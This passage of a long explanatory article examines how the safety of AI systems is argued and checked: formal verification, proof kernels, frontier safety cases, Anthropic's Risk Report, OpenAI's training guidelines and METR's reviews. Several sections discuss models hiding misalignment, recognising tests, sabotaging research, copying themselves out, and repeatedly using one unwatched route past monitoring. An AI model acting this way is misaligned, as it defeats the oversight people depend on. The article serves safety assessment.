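At this point the dependability view also requires some trust in a learned model. Suppose the assistant gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests and a learned filter misses one harmful answer in 100. An assessor can't conclude that harmful answers reach users once in 100,000 requests, because the two models may make the same mistakes. She can test the two together, but that means counting passes again, with all the assumptions this involves. The filter is easier to test than the assistant, though, because its job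 is narrower. Where nothing better is available, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend resilience, the ability to recover from failures and learn from them, but they add that this doesn't work for irreversible harms.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Other researchers want to keep the mathematical guarantee and extend it to the system's effects on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a group of 17 that includes the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, describe a family of approaches with three components:

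- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. Where nobody can give a probability, it should allow for a range of possibilities and err on the side of caution.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable, for example as a limit on the probability of a certain harm.
- **A verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

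For an AI system that controls a power grid, the world model would cover the weather, electricity demand and the ways lines fail. The specification might allow a one-in-a-million chance of a blackout each day. The strongest guarantee would be a proof by the verifier that the system always meets its specification. The verifier could instead prove a weaker guarantee, an upper limit on the probability that the system violates the specification. The weakest guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues accept is an estimate of such a limit that becomes reliable as computation increases.

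They argue that tests can't provide this, because testers may miss a serious fault and the world changes after the tests. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users bypassed its safety measures within a day of its release. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with fewer than 0.4 percent per decade once engineers understood the theory better.

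The proof holds only relative to the world model, so an assessor has to add her doubt about that model. If the verifier proves a limit of one in a million and she has 1 percent doubt about the world model, her worst-case bound is about one in 100. A stronger proof wouldn't change this. The value of the approach therefore depends on how well people can model the relevant part of the world.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that formal verification can't provide assurance against the threats that matter most. Engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only a fifth of the risk to software. Dickson argues that proofs about living things are harder still, because proving a new DNA sequence harmless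 would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Simulating a body would also require a detailed description of it to start from, and Google researchers' map of a millionth of a human brain filled 1.4 petabytes.

Bloomfield and Rushby call the proposals speculative. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that proofs about biology would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

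Defenders reply that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than theirs. Martinez Suñe points out that the approach doesn't guarantee a failure rate of zero, since the specification can contain probabilities. Another commenter notes that the DNA proposal was narrower than Dickson suggests. The aim was to prove that a synthesis machine can't make certain pathogens, which doesn't require simulating a body.

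Both replies are correct, and they make the approach more believable by claiming less for it. A machine that provably refuses every sequence on a list may still make a dangerous one that is not on it. For some threats, even a narrow guarantee is hard to imagine. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends the approach for AI systems that might be unsafe to talk to because they could exploit human psychology. A critic asked how anyone would build a cautious mathematical model of human psychology, or specify that a system must not exploit it. By contrast, engineers already have models of power grids that they can test against experience.

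### ARIA changes course

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

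The agency has since dropped much of this plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that it cancelled the part that would have trained specialised AI systems because general models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary skills. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely (Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*). ARIA moved £18 million into tools that help AI systems write formal models and proofs, with cybersecurity as the first application.

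ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists a £20 million call for this work. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, each team can receive £2.5 to £3.5 million to build a security product, which a second team then attacks with AI tools. The latest deadline for proposals was 31 October 2026, and the programme ends in late 2027. Ammann still wants to extend the methods to energy, transport and medical devices, but for now the programme mostly verifies software. The world model for software can be little more than a description of a computer. The AI system writes the software and the proof, and does not itself need to be verified.

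### Checking what the model produces

A proof can take years to find but only seconds to check. A small program called a *kernel* can check it, accepting a step only if it follows from a few fixed rules. The kernel of HOL Light, a widely used proof system, has about 400 lines of code and has been proved sound using a stronger version of the same system. If the kernel accepts a proof, it doesn't matter whether the proof came from a mathematician, a language model or random generation.

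Littlewood and Rushby note that an untrusted prover with a trusted checker is another two-channel system. Here the language model is channel A, the kernel that checks its proofs is channel B, and failure means accepting a false theorem. Even if every proof the model writes is wrong, so that $p_A$ is 1, the probability of failure is at most $p_B$, the probability that the kernel has a flaw. Littlewood and Rushby think an assessor can put the probability of this kind of flaw at one in 10,000 or less.

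The number of attempts does not matter either, unlike with a gate that lets through a fixed share of unsafe changes. If there is a one in 10,000 chance that the kernel is flawed, a model that submits a billion false proofs still has at most a one in 10,000 chance of getting any of them accepted.

AI systems can write programs in the same way, supplying a proof that the code meets its specification. If the proof fails, the verifier's error report goes back to the model, which tries again. Dalrymple expects models to find this harder to cheat than ordinary tests, because a proof must cover every case, not only those the testers chose. A model can still exploit a gap in the specification, and the sorting program that outputs only zeros would then come with a valid proof.

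Littlewood and Rushby report that researchers who used a computer to analyse human-written specifications in the formal language Z found flaws in most of them. They recommend challenging a specification by trying to prove things that should follow from it and things that should not. Ammann expects trust to become concentrated in specifications and assumptions as AI systems take over the proofs, and wants tools that help people examine both. A language model can also draft the specification, but someone then has to confirm that it describes what people want.

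Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, tried this on an AI agent that works with files. The agent proposes each action in a fixed format, and a program carries it out only if a proof shows that it meets certain conditions. In a test with deliberately unsafe actions, this blocked 67 percent of them, compared with 28 percent for a list of forbidden patterns and a target of 95 percent. It blocked no legitimate deletions. The proofs were valid, but the conditions didn't cover every kind of unsafe action. Koomullil could see from the log which conditions were missing, while engineers can usually learn less from a learned filter's mistakes.

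A specification can also demand too little useful work. As Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, observes, a system that refuses every task satisfies any rule that only forbids things. Gopinath therefore requires

$$L_{\min} \subseteq L_{\text{system}} \subseteq L_{\max},$$

where $L_{\text{system}}$ is everything the system can do, $L_{\max}$ is what it may do, and $L_{\min}$ is what it must be able to do. For a file agent, $L_{\min}$ might include deleting a file when its owner asks.

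Much of what people want from AI can't be checked this way. Bloomfield and Rushby mention strategies for real situations, which no tool can reliably evaluate in advance, and designs so original that existing simulators can't handle them, such as an aircraft with different left and right sides. Koomullil excludes creative writing and other open-ended text. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't regard it as a substitute for work on the safety of the models. A proof covers the program that a model wrote but not the model's other outputs, such as medical advice.

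## How strong are the safety claims made for frontier models today?

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Neither a guard nor a proof can yet cover most of what such a model does, so developers argue for safety mostly in prose. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that companies write and share safety cases for these models, and that governments consider using them to check compliance with future regulation. Companies have since begun to publish such arguments. An assessor can examine them as she would a reactor's safety case, by asking what the developer claims, what limit the claim sets on failure, how confident the developer is, and what the developer assumes.

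### Seven days to take a model offline

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues put numbers on part of a safety case. They started from a published template for arguing that a model isn't capable of causing serious harm through cyberattacks. The template's top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That claim rests on two others: the model wouldn't make attackers more effective at known kinds of attack, and it poses no risk of new kinds.

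Nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on catching them after release. It includes the claim that the developer needs at most seven days to notice a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline. Three smaller claims support this:

1. Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day.
2. The developer revises the safety case within the next five days.
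3. If the top claim turns out to be false, the developer takes the model offline within one day.

Each of these three claims needs a side-claim that its evidence is relevant and sufficient. The argument also needs a side-claim that the three claims together are enough, which makes seven components in total. For illustration, the researchers assumed that the evidence gave 60, 90 and 80 percent confidence in the three claims, and they also chose figures for the side-claims. The product rule then gave 20 percent confidence in the seven-day claim, and the sum of doubts gave zero.

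They also worked backwards from a target of 95 percent. If all seven components have the same confidence $p$, the sum of doubts and the product rule require

$$1 - 7(1-p) = 0.95 \quad\text{and}\quad p^7 = 0.95.$$

For 95 percent confidence in the seven-day claim, the developer would need 99.29 percent confidence in each of its seven components if the doubts are added together, or 99.27 percent if the components are independent. Barrett and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to justify that much confidence in any of the seven, and these are only a fragment of the case. If the doubts are added, a case with 100 components would need 99.95 percent confidence in each. A target of 95 percent may also be too low where the harm could be catastrophic. To cut the doubt about the seven-day claim to one in 10,000, the developer would need 99.9986 percent confidence in each component.

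The researchers caution that their result applies only when every component of the argument must hold and all are independent. In practice, the components may not be independent, because one team with one budget might do the monitoring, revise the case and switch the model off. The researchers write that both methods assume independence, but adding up the doubts doesn't require it, so 99.29 percent confidence in each component is always enough for 95 percent confidence in the whole argument. If a single cause would make all seven components false, 95 percent in each would be enough. The requirement therefore lies between 95 and 99.3 percent, depending on how much the doubts overlap.

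They also suggest that supporting the same claim with several different arguments might help. Two independent lines of evidence at about 92 percent each are as strong as one at 99.3 percent. For example, a developer might combine its own monitoring with reports from security firms. But if both depend on victims noticing an attack, both would miss a stealthy one.

Instead of claiming "no cyber risk", a developer could make the weaker claim that the chance of damage above some amount is at most 1 percent. If the weaker claim is easier to defend, it can justify a stronger belief that the system is safe. Barrett and colleagues treat that belief as a function of the claim's strength and the confidence in it, but they don't specify the function. The worst-case bound suggests multiplying the two. "No risk" at 90 percent confidence then gives 90 percent, while "at most 1 percent" at 95 percent confidence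 gives $0.99 \times 0.95$, or about 94 percent.

Better arithmetic doesn't help with the first of the three smaller claims. If a doubt remains about the monitoring, the method requires someone to assess the resulting risk by estimating how likely an unknown kind of attack is and how much harm it would do before anyone noticed. The template relied on monitoring because nobody could foresee such attacks. The researchers suggest putting more weight on resilience here. They also propose using language models instead of a panel of experts to estimate the starting probabilities, so that others can reproduce the estimates, though these could still be wrong.

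### Anthropic's "low" risk

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misalignment would lead the company's deployed models to act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In August 2026, the company raised its rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

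The new rating appears in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the models the company had on 15 July, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" that was slightly more capable overall. The section on misalignment is structured as a safety case with eight main claims. It deals with eight ways a model might use its access to an organisation's systems to cause a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers.

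*making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out how the claims fit together. Misalignment may be known or unknown, and the unknown kind may be *pervasive*, affecting behaviour on a wide range of inputs, or *context-dependent*, appearing only on particular ones. The risk from each kind is a product of three factors, which are roughly these:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Catastrophic harm it would lead to | Chance that safeguards fail |
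|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, for this factor and the next together | | Low |

Ratings given in words are hard to multiply. In the second row, one reader might take "very low" to mean 5 percent and "somewhat low" to mean 40 percent. The middle factor has no rating, so she has to assume the worst case, 100 percent, and gets a risk of 2 percent. Another reader could just as correctly take the two ratings to mean 0.1 percent and 20 percent and get a risk of 0.02 percent, a hundred times lower.

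The argument depends most on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. In several later claims, Anthropic reasons that there is little misalignment because nobody has found more, which follows only if a model couldn't have hidden more.

Suppose an assessor starts with a 10 percent probability that a model is severely misaligned. If the model can't hide misalignment, a search will find it 95 percent of the time, so finding nothing lowers her probability to about 0.6 percent. If the model can hide it perfectly, her probability should stay at 10 percent. If she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a misaligned model could hide it perfectly, finding nothing lowers her probability to 1.6 percent. Even a search that always found unhidden misalignment would lower it only to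 1.1 percent. To lower it further, she needs evidence about the model's ability to hide misalignment. Among the limitations of its assessment, Anthropic lists that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

The claim about safeguards has a similar weakness. Anthropic argues that a model set on causing harm would probably try several times, often where the company is watching, and that the company would notice at least one attempt and act. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of being noticed, the company has a 97 percent chance of noticing at least one of ten independent attempts. But a model that has found one unwatched route may use it every time, and the chance of noticing any of the ten is then still only 30 percent.

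Anthropic also has to claim that the eight routes to catastrophe it considers cover enough of the risk. The LessWrong post calls the company's defence of this claim unsatisfying because it is essentially that the company tried hard to think of others. A list of reactor hazards may also be incomplete, but engineers have operated reactors for decades and have had accidents to learn from.

Some safety claims assume that a safeguard is switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes an 11-month gap in which filters against bioweapons requests were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Contractors are presumably less likely than the public to want such weapons, so the gap may have done no harm, but it led Anthropic to downgrade a verdict it had published in February. Anyone who accepted that verdict should have had some doubt about whether the filters were running,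 and a careful study of how well the filters worked wouldn't have reduced that doubt.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for an earlier stage, before a model is finished. They cover *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is a challenge.

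Its reason is that new complexity emerges at each level of capability, which makes it harder to rely on experience with older models. Anthropic does rely on such experience to some extent, arguing in part that earlier, less capable models trained in similar ways showed no severe pervasive misalignment. It also concedes that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing the safety case for a training run. The case must cover the training itself, the model's isolation from outside systems, and monitoring during training. Another staff member then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and each can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority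 alert in time, the run pauses automatically. Staff must also have a plan for pausing all affected runs if someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case.

These are sensible ways to find doubts and to limit the damage when an argument is wrong. The automatic pause is a simple guard, but it can act only on misbehaviour that the monitoring has flagged. None of the steps specifies a failure rate or a required level of confidence, so two reviewers with very different amounts of doubt could both decline to use their veto.

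### What outsiders can add

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August report on different terms. The reviews are *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), which deals with AI systems that speed up AI research.

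| | Misalignment, 20 October | Automated research, 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewers saw | Anthropic's internal version of the report only | A private version of the report and extensive other non-public data |
| What Anthropic could do | Veto the review or redact any part | Redact non-public information |
| What METR disclosed | Anthropic made no redactions, and the conclusions did not change | All redactions important to its conclusions |

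Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight and expect different terms in future. Anthropic had announced new terms five days before they published. Under the new terms, six METR staff get access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them.

The difference in access affects which doubts a reviewer can reduce. Someone who has only the report can find a step that doesn't follow, but she can't discover that a filter was off unless the company already knows and has written it down. With internal records, she can check. Preparing those records can also help the company find problems. Anthropic was assembling transcripts to share with METR when it found the fourth of its hacking incidents, which had happened about seven months earlier, in January 2026, and which its own search had missed. The right to disclose redactions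 is also valuable, because without it a reader can't tell whether a review's most important paragraph was removed.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Such a threshold is of little use if informed people can't agree on whether a model has crossed it. This disagreement became public because METR had enough data to form its own view and could publish it.

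The more METR's evidence differs from Anthropic's, the more its agreement should reduce doubt. If a reviewer relies on the same tests, multiplying the two probabilities of error would count those tests twice. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment. That review may catch mistakes in reasoning, but it is weak evidence about whether Claude models conceal things.

Even with full access, a reviewer can't measure failure rates that are too low for testing to measure, or recognise misalignment that a model hides from everyone. Reviews also take time. METR's second review appeared 16 weeks after the date that Anthropic's report covers, and Anthropic had released newer models by then.

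### What a regulator would accept

Nuclear regulators are considering learned components for much narrower jobs, such as inspecting images of equipment or predicting when a pump needs maintenance. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy wrote for the British regulator ONR, recommends considering the whole system before analysing the hazards of the AI component, and looks for uses where the plant can tolerate the component's unreliability. Design and maintenance are promising because people may be better able to check the output there before it affects anything.

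Adelard is more pessimistic about systems that keep learning in service. Assuring them would require showing that every possible change in behaviour is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. It also warns that human supervision may not be an easy remedy, since operators would have to recognise and diagnose the AI's faults as they emerge. Some AI may enter systems without anyone deciding to install it, because commercial software is likely to contain more and more code written by language models.

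A safety system with a learned part would presumably get no more generous a limit than ONR's $10^{-4}$ for other software. Here is how that kind of claim compares with what the developers offer:

| Case | Claim | Confidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety software, at ONR's limit | Fails on at most one demand in 10,000 | 95 to 99 percent | Evidence reflects real demands |
| Barrett and colleagues' fragment | Developer notices a new attack and takes the model offline within seven days | 20 percent, with illustrative inputs | All seven components hold |
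| Anthropic, August 2026 | Catastrophic risk from misalignment is "low" | In words, such as "unlikely" | Models can't secretly undermine oversight |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | None about a particular model, since these are guidelines | Senior reviewers decide | Monitoring catches misbehaviour during training |

Aviation has no settled procedure for learned components to compare, but the FAA's failure rates show how far testing could take one. With 99 percent confidence and no failures, testers would need about 4,600 hours for the limit on minor failures, $10^{-3}$ per hour. For major failures they would need 460,000 hours, which 50 copies could complete in about a year. Hazardous failures would take 46 million hours, or more than 5,000 copies for a year, and catastrophic ones 4.6 billion. Testing alone might therefore support a learned component whose failure has minor effects, and with a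 lot of effort one whose failure has major effects. (The hours would also have to resemble real flights, and the network would have to stay the same.)

A reactor or an aircraft also has a defined use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) includes this in its definition of a safety case, which has to show that a system is safe enough "in a given context". A maintenance tool has such a context, but a general-purpose model may draft a letter in one conversation and run commands on a company's servers in the next, so its developer has to cover all of these uses in the safety case or restrict them.

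### Are cases without numbers worth having?

Supporters of safety cases think developers should use them without waiting for reliable numbers. *Safety Cases*, written by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute, argues that these cases can help developers demonstrate safety to decision-makers, while acknowledging open questions about the method. Barrett and colleagues found credible probabilities hard to obtain, but they expect that trying to estimate them will lead to better cases because it makes people look for doubts systematically.

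The LessWrong post is a small piece of evidence for this view. Its writer had only the published report, yet identified the assumption that most of the argument depends on and called one supporting claim weak. A bare statement that the models are safe would have given a critic no assumptions or supporting claims to examine. Barrett and colleagues also mention an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved said the reviewers found it because they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

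A safety case can go wrong by starting from the conclusion its writers want and collecting support for it. Some experts in a survey that Barrett and colleagues cite warned that without thorough outside evaluation, safety cases could become a "box-checking exercise". The format can also make an argument look stronger than it is. People trust a safety case for an airliner partly because aircraft certified this way have a good record over decades. A frontier developer can copy the structure, with numbered claims and supporting evidence, but has no such record. The LessWrong writer welcomed Anthropic's effort but found many of the arguments "hand-wavy".

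Barrett and colleagues answer the worry about bias by comparing developers to defence lawyers, who may argue for one side because a prosecutor argues for the other. OpenAI's dissent gives someone the job of arguing the other side. But a court also has a judge who works for neither side, and under OpenAI's guidelines its own senior leaders hold the veto. Outside reviewers such as METR can challenge the argument in public, but they don't decide whether training continues.

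Both sides are right, but about different uses of a safety case. A case made in words rather than numbers can help engineers decide which assumption to investigate next, even if the case is wrong. Someone using it to decide whether to release a model needs to know how much doubt remains, and "low" could mean one in 50 or one in a million. Developers could partly answer this objection by giving a probability range for each word they use. The ranges would mostly be guesses at first, but a change from "very low" to "low" would then have a definite size, and outsiders could ask for the evidence behind it.
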